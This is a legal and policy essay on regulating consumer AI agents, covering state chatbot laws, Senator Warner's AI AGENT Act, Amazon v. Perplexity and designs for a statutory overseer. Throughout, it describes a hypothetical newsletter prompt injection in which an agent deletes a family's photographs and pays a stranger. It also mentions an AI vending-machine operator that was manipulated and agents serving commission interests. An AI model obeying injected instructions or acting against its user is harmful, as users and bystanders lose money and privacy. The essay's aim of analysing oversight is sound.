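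Adam's Law could help a little more if the user were a child. The harms an operator must assess include reasonably foreseeable financial harm from a child's use of the chatbot. An operator that let a 15-year-old's agent make payments would arguably have to consider hidden instructions and take reasonable measures against them, and a prosecutor could seek a penalty if it did not. The child could not sue over a poor risk assessment, because private claims cover only some of the duties, such as the crisis protocol and the default settings. For those claims, a purely financial loss must exceed $1,000.

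California's crisis protocol requirement is more useful as a model for agent laws than as a rule for agents themselves. It bars operators from running a companion chatbot unless they have decided in advance how to respond to a particular danger. A legislature could similarly bar companies from offering an agent with access to payments unless they maintain a protocol for suspected hijacking. The protocol might require the agent to pause, alert its owner and keep the relevant log.

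A similar rule for agents would require more of a company than the existing companion chatbot laws do. A companion's operator checks what the user writes for signs of danger, but an agent's operator would also have to check what strangers write to the user and what the agent then does. Intervening is also riskier with an agent, because stopping it unnecessarily while it books a trip can leave a family with a flight and no hotel, whereas showing a user an unneeded hotline number is a small nuisance.

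Time limits carry over well to agents and would work like the stopping condition in Microsoft's draft code. Default settings that only a parent can change would also work for a child's spending limit. The ban on persistent memory would not carry over, since an agent that forgot its instructions every day would be of little use. The First Amendment would be a smaller obstacle to most rules for agents, because a bank transfer is conduct rather than speech, though emails that an agent sends for its owner would be a harder case.

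### When the operator rents the model

SB 243 applies to whoever makes the chatbot available, so a small company that builds an agent on a rented model is the operator. The model provider is the operator of its own app but probably not of an app its customer builds. New York's law also covers affiliates and owners, so it would reach the small company's parent but not an unrelated company that only supplies the model.

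Putting most of these duties on the operator, which sells the agent, is reasonable because it sees more of the conversation than the model provider does. The operator can set a timer, display a hotline number and run its own detection software. But if the model flatters children or claims to have feelings, the operator can only filter the answers, change its instructions to the model or switch to another model.

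Under Adam's Law, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases an update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. If the model provider replaces the model without notice, the operator may have made such a change without knowing it. A careful operator would therefore need a contract that guarantees advance notice or lets it stay on the old version while it tests the new one, but none of these laws requires the model provider to agree to those terms.

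Companies that the statutes leave out may still be sued. Google was still a defendant when Garcia's case settled, although Google maintained that it had only invested in the app's maker and provided services. The statutes offer less protection to someone who runs an open-weight model at home with free software. A volunteer who publishes the software might count as an operator, because publishing it arguably makes it available, but the volunteer cannot detect a crisis in a conversation that never leaves the user's computer.

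## The AI AGENT Act and the limits on refusing an agent

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced on 21 July 2026, would give agents that act for consumers duties similar to those that state laws give companion chatbots. It would also stop the largest online platforms from shutting out other companies' agents without good reason. A platform that can exclude unsafe agents can also exclude rivals, and the bill is meant to limit the exclusion of rivals while still letting platforms keep unsafe agents out.

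Senator Mark Warner (2026) released a discussion draft on 29 June to collect comments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes an introduced bill with the same main parts: a right to send an agent to a platform, rules on access, duties to the user, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition authority.

### A right to send an agent

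Senator Mark Warner's June draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The agent could manage the user's purchases, posts, account settings and other interactions "on the same terms as a user".

The draft defines a platform as large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It covers social media, online shops, personal finance and AI services. It would therefore probably apply to JPMorgan Chase, which blocks agents that try to log in with customers' credentials.

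Such a platform would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If it connects its own agent, it would have to offer competitors a functionally equivalent interface. It could charge agents that use the interface heavily. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

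An agent's provider must register with the FTC before the agent uses one of these interfaces. Warner's summary presents this as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. But the FTC may let companies register by vouching for themselves, and it has 180 days to evaluate each registration. The draft does not clearly require the agent to wait for the result, so a bad agent might operate for months before anyone examined it.

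The FTC may also recognise independent bodies to certify agents. No such body may get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, though all of its revenue could still come from fees paid by the companies it certifies.

### Duties that no contract can remove

Warner argues in Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) that an agent with access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", much as a trustee must. Under the June draft, an agent must:

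- protect the user's data, use it only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never use it for advertising, profiling or sale;
- avoid acting for its own benefit at the user's expense, causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or departing from the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position;
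- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request, except for records the user has told it to delete;
- pass its authority to another company's agent or AI system only if the user has specifically agreed and the recipient is bound by the same duties.

No contract, terms of service or user consent can waive these duties. A clause like Google's, which makes users responsible for what Gemini does, could not release an agent from them.

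The inbox agent that followed instructions in a newsletter, deleted the family photographs and paid a stranger 900 euros would have broken the second duty, because no user who asks for a tidy mailbox expects such a deletion or payment. The records would list both actions but might not identify the newsletter as the cause, since the record-keeping duty covers what the agent did and not what it read.

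It is less clear who would be liable for the violation. The duties fall on the agent, which, as software, cannot pay a fine. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes an agent's violations to the provider when they form a "pattern or practice". An attack that reached 100,000 users would probably qualify, but one family's loss might not if the provider's general precautions were reasonable. A separate clause lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent has violated the duties, and it does not mention a pattern. Deregistration would shut out all of that provider's customers, so the FTC is unlikely to use it over a single mistake.

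The draft treats a violation as a breach of an FTC consumer protection rule and counts each affected user separately. The maximum civil penalty for such a breach is more than $50,000, so a violation affecting 100,000 users could in theory lead to more than $5 billion in penalties. The FTC can also seek refunds for consumers. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue, so victims could get compensation under the draft only if the FTC brought a case.

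The rule on passing on authority could also affect companies that supply models for other companies' agents. An agent provider that lets another company's model choose every step has arguably passed some of the user's authority to an AI system operated by that company, which would then owe the user the same duties. The agent provider could respond that the model only proposes actions, while the provider's own software carries them out. The draft supports either reading, and adding a sentence about models would clarify which one applies.

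### When a platform may refuse

The June draft gives platforms four grounds for keeping an agent out.

| Ground | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The provider has not registered | None beyond the missing registration |
| The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity | None beyond the repetition |
| The customer has withdrawn consent | The customer uses a method set by the FTC |
| The agent fails the platform's privacy or security standards | The standards must be reasonably necessary to address a threat, and public; the platform must explain the refusal to the provider, report it to the FTC and allow time to comply |

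The last ground for refusing an agent is the most useful for safety and the easiest to abuse. The draft lets the platform block the agent first and justify the decision afterwards. The agent provider has 14 days to meet the standards, a provisional figure that Warner left in brackets, but the platform can keep the agent out in the meantime, so it can stop an attack before the companies settle their dispute.

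The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. That test favours the platform because it chooses what to submit. Public reports of refusals might be a better check, because outsiders could see if a platform found security faults mainly in its competitors' agents.

A platform can sometimes stop an agent's action without excluding the agent. The draft gives an agent no greater access than its user has, so a bank that would hold an unusual payment from a customer could presumably hold the same payment from the customer's agent. In the case of the 900 euros, holding the payment would be quicker and do much less damage than banning the agent.

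### Users who are their own provider

The June draft's definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent only for themselves. Somebody who runs OpenClaw at home and wants it to use a large platform's interface would have to register with the FTC. They would also have to take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent kept records, acted prudently and stayed loyal to them as its only user.

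This clause gives a private user the duties of a company, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts private users from a deployer's duties. The clause applies even when both the agent and the model run at home, where no company can monitor the model. Connecting OpenClaw to a hosted model would not obviously change the result, because the model provider neither operates nor offers the agent.

The clause has a sensible purpose. Platforms may refuse unregistered agents, so if private people could not register, only companies' agents would have a right of access. Warner could keep that benefit by letting home users register and identify their agents without imposing duties to themselves. The FTC is unlikely to fine people for breaching a duty of loyalty to themselves, though it might have good reason to deregister a home agent that harmed others.

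### Who pays for an unauthorised act

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine names liability as one of the bill's main unresolved issues. The bill does not divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent does something its user did not authorise. It also does not establish when an agent can bind its user to a contract. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected.

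Registration could even make the user's position worse. A registered agent would carry verifiable proof that the user had appointed it, so a seller could reasonably treat its orders as genuine. That proof would remain valid even if instructions in a newsletter had hijacked the agent.

The June draft leaves part of this problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm "to businesses and the Government" from agents' actions that result from fraud, misuse or genuine mistake. The group's task omits harm to consumers, although they are the most likely to lose money when their own agent makes a mistake.

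Davis Wright Tremaine also asks how much the required access would expose platforms to attack, and when persuading an agent becomes manipulating it. A seller may write a product page to appeal to agents, which is close to advertising, or hide an instruction to buy in the page, which is prompt injection. Many cases will fall between the two. In Tech Policy Press, the law professor Ellen Goodman wrote that the prerequisites for the June draft, including privacy and security protections, were not yet in place.

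Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate without cosponsors, and the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Without a statute of this kind, American courts have had to apply anti-hacking laws. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for a customer. Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

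Both companies had reasonable arguments. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet did not pause for confirmation on a payment page, so a shop had some reason to worry about what the agent might buy. Amazon also earns money from advertisements that an agent can ignore.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, because it kept entering Amazon's systems after Amazon had told it to stop. She barred its agents from Amazon's site. Jones Day reports that she relied on *Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that users' permission did not protect a company once Facebook had told it to stay out.

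The Ninth Circuit first suspended her order and then vacated it on 4 August. Writing for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Milan Smith held that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

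Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court, and Amazon could still win it, because the appeals court decided only whether to ban the assistant while the case continues.

The ruling does not require Amazon to admit Comet, and Amazon can still try to detect and block it. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will rely more on their terms of service. But those terms bind the customer. If Amazon enforced them by closing accounts, the customer would suffer first, even though Perplexity designed the agent.

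The court's reasoning also separates responsibility from control. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant, which sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity can thus see and stop the agent at every step, but under these laws the visit to Amazon is probably the user's. The court decided who accesses a computer, not who bears a loss, so a bank would be stretching the ruling if it cited it to argue that an agent's payments are the customer's own.

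The ruling may also weaken the bargain in Warner's bill. Davis Wright Tremaine note that the bill does not deal with agents that control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. It provides a separate "door" for registered agents. A company whose agent can already enter through the browser has less reason to register and accept duties of care and loyalty. Platforms could refuse an unregistered agent only if they recognised it as an agent, and few agents identify themselves reliably.

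### Access to phone functions in the EU

The EU already has a law against this kind of exclusion. The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission has designated, including Apple and Google. Article 6(7) requires them to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that their own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how this applies to AI services that compete with Gemini on Android. A competitor would want features like Computer Control, which only preinstalled assistants can use.

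A gatekeeper may still take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of its system, but it must justify them. Google would therefore have trouble defending a rule that blocked every assistant the phone's maker had not chosen if asking users to confirm each payment would protect them nearly as well.

The exception covers some dangers more clearly than others. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox clearly threatens Android's integrity. An agent that follows instructions in a newsletter and pays a stranger does not affect how Android works, so Google would have to argue that the article also lets it protect the user's money. It would be odd if gatekeepers could protect the phone but not its owner, though the article's wording makes Google's argument harder than it should be.

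The Digital Markets Act also imposes no duty of care or loyalty on the company that gains access. Any such duties must come from other EU laws, most of which deal with product safety or security. Gatekeepers can respond to the access rule by withholding a feature altogether, which protects no competitor and leaves users with fewer choices. Apple did this in 2024 when it kept iPhone Mirroring from EU users and blamed the Act.

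### What existing law already covers

General consumer law already applies to the companies that sell AI agents. A company that lies about its agent's safety deceives consumers, even if no statute mentions AI. But existing law does less for a private person whose agent has been hijacked, so a law written for agents may still be useful.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, consumers can also claim compensation if digital content supplied to them damages their other digital content because the trader failed to take reasonable care. This right might cover the deleted photographs, although a court could decide that a cloud-based agent is a service rather than digital content.

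The stolen money is a harder case. British banks must reimburse up to £85,000 to many customers whom fraudsters trick into making a payment. But here the fraudster used a newsletter to trick the agent, and its owner never saw the request. A bank could argue that the scheme does not apply, or that the customer was grossly negligent in letting an agent make payments. Britain also has no general equivalent of the EU deployer's duty to appoint an overseer, so existing law makes no one responsible for monitoring the agent.

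The FTC's main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial. An agent provider would argue that its customers could have avoided the loss by reading the permission prompts. The evidence on how people answer prompts is a good rebuttal, but the FTC would have to establish it in each case.

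Section 5 normally brings no fine for a first violation, and private individuals cannot sue under it. Warner's draft would introduce fines for first violations but would still not let individuals sue. Federal law on electronic payments limits consumers' liability for unauthorised transfers, but it generally treats a transfer as authorised if the consumer gave somebody else the means to make it. Congress wrote that rule with people in mind. If a court applies it to software, consumers who connected an agent to their account could lose the protection if the agent is hijacked.

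## Arguments for and against a statutory residual overseer

Neither present EU law nor the AI AGENT Act bill clearly requires a company to watch one private person's agent and stop it when it goes wrong. A legislature could impose such a duty. The argument for doing so, pieced together from writing on accidents, online platforms and agents, has five steps:

1. Consumer agents can cause serious harm to their users and to other people.
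2. Users cannot oversee their agents adequately.
3. Agent providers, model providers or host platforms can do so at lower cost.
4. Voluntary practice and liability leave too little oversight.
5. The law should therefore assign oversight to one or more of these companies.

The case for a statutory duty is incomplete if it shows only that oversight could prevent a lot of harm. Supporters also have to show that this benefit would outweigh any loss of privacy, competition and personal freedom.

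### Cheap prevention and gatekeepers

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued, roughly, that the law should place the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid them most cheaply. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and act on that comparison.

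An example with invented figures shows why the user is rarely the party best placed to prevent losses. Suppose an agent has a million users, and one in 1,000 of them loses 900 euros a year to a hijacked payment. The average loss is 90 cents per user a year. Checking the agent for five minutes a week takes more than four hours a year, worth about 65 euros at 15 euros an hour, so it is sensible for users not to check. If the agent provider can prevent two thirds of the losses by delaying payments to new recipients, at a cost of 300,000 euros a year, it saves its users 600,000 euros, though the delays will annoy some of them.

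The criminal who sends the malicious newsletter could most easily prevent the harm, by not sending it. But Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, point out that bad actors online are often hard to identify, out of legal reach or unable to pay. In those cases, lawmakers and courts have to look for someone else to hold responsible.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, developed a theory for such cases. Gatekeeper liability falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as an accountant can refuse to approve false accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing it:

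- practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct;
- private incentives for gatekeeping are missing or inadequate;
- the gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them;
- legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties. The newsletter attack easily meets the condition about penalties, since the sender may be anonymous and on another continent. It also meets the condition about market alternatives better than many frauds do, because the sender cannot choose which agent a family uses the way a dishonest company can look for a laxer accountant. However, the sender can write to millions of people and rob those with the weakest agents.

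Gatekeeper theory is of little use when an agent deletes the photographs because it misunderstood its owner, since there is no wrongdoer for a gatekeeper to refuse. Calabresi's approach covers both misunderstandings and attacks, so a statute based on it could require the agent to stop before anyone had established whether an attacker was involved.

### How serious is the harm?

A fair objection is that there is little evidence of serious harm to households. The family with the deleted photographs is hypothetical. The best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved companies, software developers and laboratory tests, and irreversible actions were rare in the traffic that Anthropic analysed. People can also make expensive mistakes with email programs and online banking, and nobody proposes an overseer for those.

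Supporters of a statutory overseer reply that agents now have access to the same accounts, and that one successful attack can be repeated against 100,000 people in an afternoon. It makes sense to decide who should be able to stop such an attack before one happens.

Agents also affect people who never chose to use them. Spier and Van Loo consider the case for platform liability strongest when the victims are "involuntary bystanders", who cannot protect themselves by staying away. If an agent leaks letters from a user's sister about her cancer treatment, the sister cannot punish the provider by cancelling a subscription, because she is not its customer.

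These points justify concern about a few kinds of action, such as payments, permanent deletion and the disclosure of private information, but not supervision of everything an agent does, including its choice of restaurant.

### Can users watch their own agents?

In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo (2026) applies the term to anyone who helps consumers in a market, including human brokers. He argues that people seek such help because they cannot do the task themselves, so they often cannot judge how well the helper does it. They also trust helpers too readily. In a US survey from 1979 and 1980, 72 percent of home buyers wrongly believed that the broker working with the seller represented them.

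In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for unreliable human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on AI systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. Busch, in *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (2025), expects that consumers could soon hand buying decisions to "Custobots" and asks whether EU consumer law is ready for them.

One objection is that users failed under bad conditions in the experiments on permission prompts, and that fewer and clearer prompts would make them better overseers. This is partly right, but even the ordinary users who did best in those experiments let through about 40 percent of the actions they had not asked for.

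A more worrying objection is that users will relax if they know that a company is watching. The effect depends on how careful they were before. Suppose the company catches half of all harmful actions and users stop checking altogether. Users who used to catch 13.6 percent, like Anthropic's testers, would be much safer, but those who used to catch 59.6 percent, like the participants in Yan's study, would be worse off. A duty to oversee agents therefore needs a minimum standard of performance, because a weak overseer that users trust could do more harm than having none.

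Another objection is that a statutory overseer could intrude on users' autonomy. An adult may want to delete 20,000 photographs after a divorce, and may resent a company that asks whether this is wise. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) criticises traditional gatekeeper theory for concentrating on misconduct and paying little attention to the rights of the people subject to gatekeepers' control. The criticism applies more strongly here, since the user of a hijacked agent is the victim. The best answer is for the overseer to ask only whether the user really wants the action, not whether it is wise, and to let the action proceed if the user confirms it, unless it would harm somebody else.

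### Can companies do it more cheaply?

An article in Lawfare argues that the developer of an agent is generally the "least cost avoider", because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost through its prices. Sharkey, a law professor, finds similar reasoning in court decisions that hold online shops liable because they can better prevent harm from the products sold there. Automation has also made supervision cheaper. Spier and Van Loo note that Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely automatically.

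A statute should choose the residual overseer based on what a company is able to prevent, not on whether it already monitors its agents. In the 1990s, one American court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor and spared it liability for a defamatory newsletter. Another court held its competitor Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy screened its message boards. Such reasoning gives companies a reason not to monitor.

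The main objection to relying on companies is that each sees only part of what happens. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, argued that making online marketplaces liable for defective products would have little deterrent effect, because they can do little to keep those products out. That is a good argument for exempting app stores from liability, since they examine an agent before anyone uses it. Kraakman would call such a store a "bouncer", who turns people away at the door. An agent provider whose software runs every step is closer to his "chaperone", who has a continuing relationship with the client and can influence its behaviour.

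An automated overseer can itself be fooled. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. A later version, with a better model and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Automated oversight that works well among colleagues may fail among people trying to get something for nothing, as most attackers of a consumer agent would be.

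But some precautions, such as a delay before the first payment to a new recipient, require little understanding. The bank may be able to impose that delay more cheaply than the agent provider, because it already looks for fraud. US law offers a precedent, since it requires credit card companies, as Van Loo describes, to investigate disputed charges and lets them withhold the money from the seller in the meantime. Supporters of an agent overseer can rightly point out that a bank sees only payments and can do nothing about photographs or leaked letters. The cheapest overseer therefore differs from one kind of harm to another, and the third step of the argument is sound only if it allows for several overseers.

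It also leaves out the loss of privacy, which falls on the user and on everyone who writes to them. A provider estimating the cost of monitoring counts staff and computing power but does not have to count that loss. Software that reads the whole mailbox may therefore be a greater burden overall than the provider's estimate suggests.

### Would companies do it anyway?

The economist Mitchell Polinsky and the legal scholar Steven Shavell have argued that product liability often adds little to safety. As Spier and Van Loo summarise their argument, buyers will pay more for safer products and avoid dangerous ones, regulators address much of the remaining risk, and lawsuits are expensive. An agent provider can make a similar case. Few people will keep an agent that empties their bank account, and Anthropic made automated review the default in most of its apps although no law required it to.

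Spier and Van Loo reply that the argument works best in mature industries with well-informed customers. Users of online platforms often cannot judge the risks, so the market does not properly reward a company for reducing them. The same problem applies to agents, because most providers disclose little about how they monitor their agents. Companies can also withdraw voluntary safeguards, as Twitter did when it laid off many of its staff and cut back its content moderation after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

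Liability fills only part of the gap. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover stolen money. Proving a claim may also be difficult. *Acting with AI* (2026) predicts that courts will struggle with the long and partly opaque chains of cause and effect that arise when an agent takes many steps alone, such as when a user tells it to book the cheapest flight to a conference. It contrasts this with a user who asks a model to draft an email and then decides whether to send it.

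Companies' conflicts of interest strengthen the case for a duty but also make it harder to choose who should have it. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* reports on a University of Washington and Princeton study that tested AI models when advertising interests conflicted with the user's, and says such helpers are "probably not" on the user's side. Van Loo cites a lawsuit against the shopping app Honey, which allegedly promised customers the coupons that applied to their purchases but used worse ones that earned it a commission.

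A company that earns a commission on a purchase is a poor judge of whether its agent should have made it. The commission gives the company no reason to tolerate theft or the loss of photographs, so the law can safely give it a duty to prevent those harms. Bad purchases call for a duty of loyalty instead, like the one in Senator Warner's bill. In Tech Policy Press, Goodman notes Kolt's finding that loyalty is difficult to apply to AI agents and would need mechanisms in both their design and their regulation. For example, an agent that buys the wrong shoes may be disloyal or may have misjudged what its owner likes.

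### The price of a duty

An overseer with a duty to stop dangerous agents also needs the power to stop them, and can misuse that power. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) supports using companies to enforce the law but warns that a poorly designed system would create a large area of "unaccountable authority". His 2026 article describes Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. Twitter withdrew the app's free access, and the app closed. A platform with a legal duty to keep users safe would have a respectable excuse for cutting off a competitor's agent in the same way.

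In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, Bartholomew and Becher raise a broader question about who controls consumption once software chooses and buys for people. Making the largest technology companies the official overseers of that software would do little to reduce their influence. Laidlaw observes that private gatekeepers are also not bound by the norms of professionalism and public service that normally apply to public institutions.

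Governments could misuse the power too. Zittrain thought that courts should not order makers of operating systems to disable other companies' software, because a short panic could then lead to lasting restrictions. He was writing about music piracy, which is a weaker reason to intervene than an emptied bank account, but his worry still applies. Goodman points out that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2026 that the president can dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to politics.

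Companies can already stop a dangerous agent, and nothing above shows that this power should not exist. The arguments support a statute that makes companies give reasons for using it, apply the same rules to their own agents and accept outside review.

Over-blocking is a more common problem, as it is with companion chatbots. A legislature can reduce it by punishing only unreasonable failures, giving users a remedy for wrongful suspensions, and requiring companies to check only a short list of actions. With a million users and 40 actions each a day, a reviewer that wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, as Anthropic's did, makes about 160,000 mistakes a day. If it checks only irreversible actions, and these are 0.8 percent of the total, it makes about 1,300. The real figure would probably be higher, because irreversible actions look suspicious more often, but still far below 160,000.

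Small developers are the hardest group to accommodate. Zittrain feared that broad liability for software would leave the industry without a "middle class", because large companies could afford lawyers, anonymous amateurs could ignore the law, and the law-abiding firms in between would give up. It would be better to relieve small firms of audits and reports than to exempt them altogether, since a small firm's agent can also empty an account. They would still have to provide the same basic protections as large firms, such as a delay on payments to new recipients, which even a small company can build.

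### Four ways to write the law

A legislature could respond to these arguments in at least four ways. The table shows how each would apply to the case in which a newsletter caused an agent to delete the family photographs and pay 900 euros to a stranger.

| Design | Who acts | Main costs | If agent and model run at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to supply working controls | The user, helped by default limits | Design work; some delays | The user can remove the controls |
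| Duty to watch for defined serious harms | The agent provider | Automated checks of private activity; false alarms | No company can watch |
| Agent provider first, host platform as backstop | The agent provider; the platform if the provider fails | The same, plus more power for platforms | The operating system can block the program, but not reliably |
| Liability without an oversight duty | Nobody has to; the provider may pay later | Lawsuits; losses that nobody compensates | There is usually nobody to sue |

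**Working controls.** Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such controls for high-risk systems, and Goodman reads Warner's draft as requiring both a kill switch and reliable records of what an agent did and why. This design is the cheapest and intrudes least on privacy, but its value depends almost entirely on the default settings. A stop button alone would not have helped the family, but a holding folder for deleted files and a pause before payments to new recipients probably would have.

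However, users can switch such limits off, and some will approve payments without reading the prompt. The company has no duty to notice when thousands of agents start paying the same account. Goodman also doubts that anyone can yet reliably explain why an agent acted, so the records may be less useful than they seem.

**Defined serious harms.** This hypothetical design, included for comparison, is adapted from the crisis protocols that California requires for companion chatbots. The statute would list a few dangers, such as large payments to strangers, mass deletion and sending passwords. The agent provider's software would have to check for these and pause the agent when it found one. In the example, it would stop the deletion and the payment and wait for the user to answer.

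A statutory list of covered actions limits both surveillance and false alarms, but attackers can use it to see what to avoid. If the statute covered payments above 500 euros, they would ask for 490. The regulator would have to update the list, and companies would need to look at patterns as well as single payments. A model provider that recognises an attack campaign should have to warn the agent providers it supplies, but not supervise their customers.

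The option of using a platform as a backstop is also a construction, based on an idea in the Product Liability Directive, under which an app store can become liable if it does not name a responsible company in time. The agent provider would have the duty to monitor, and the host platform would have to act only if the provider could not be found or ignored a warning. Spier and Van Loo suggest a similar notice requirement, like the one in copyright law, for cases where a platform would have particular difficulty detecting harm itself.

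The backstop would do little for the first family, because somebody has to discover the attack before anyone can report it. It could protect many others from an agent whose maker has gone bankrupt or stopped answering emails. It would also give platforms a reason to disable competitors' products, so it needs the safeguards in Warner's draft, such as public standards and an appeal.

This design is the only one of the four that gives a company a duty towards an agent that runs entirely at home, and it uses the method that Zittrain liked least. It also would not work very well. The makers of the file-sharing program Grokster closed their business after losing in the Supreme Court, but copies already on people's computers kept working. Users could also get round a block, for example by changing the agent's code. To prevent that, the law would have to restrict what people may run on their own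 computers, and protecting them from their own software is far from enough to justify that restriction.

**Liability alone.** In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, negligence law as a way to govern the makers of foundation models, the large general models on which agents run. He notes that regulation before release is weak for now, so his argument does not rule out an oversight duty later. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was not careful enough, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. According to Spier and Van Loo, either rule can lead companies to take worthwhile precautions, provided courts set damages and the standard of care correctly.

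Liability lets each company choose its own precautions and does not require anyone to read private mail. But the damages are too low if the law does not cover stolen money, and negligence law also deals mainly with physical injury. If the EU extended its directive to cover such theft, the family could recover the 900 euros, though not their photographs. A duty to watch cannot recover money that has already been stolen.

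Liability offers little to people who run a free agent at home. Whichever of the four designs becomes law, they will have to rely on their own backups and on whatever checks their bank and storage company make.
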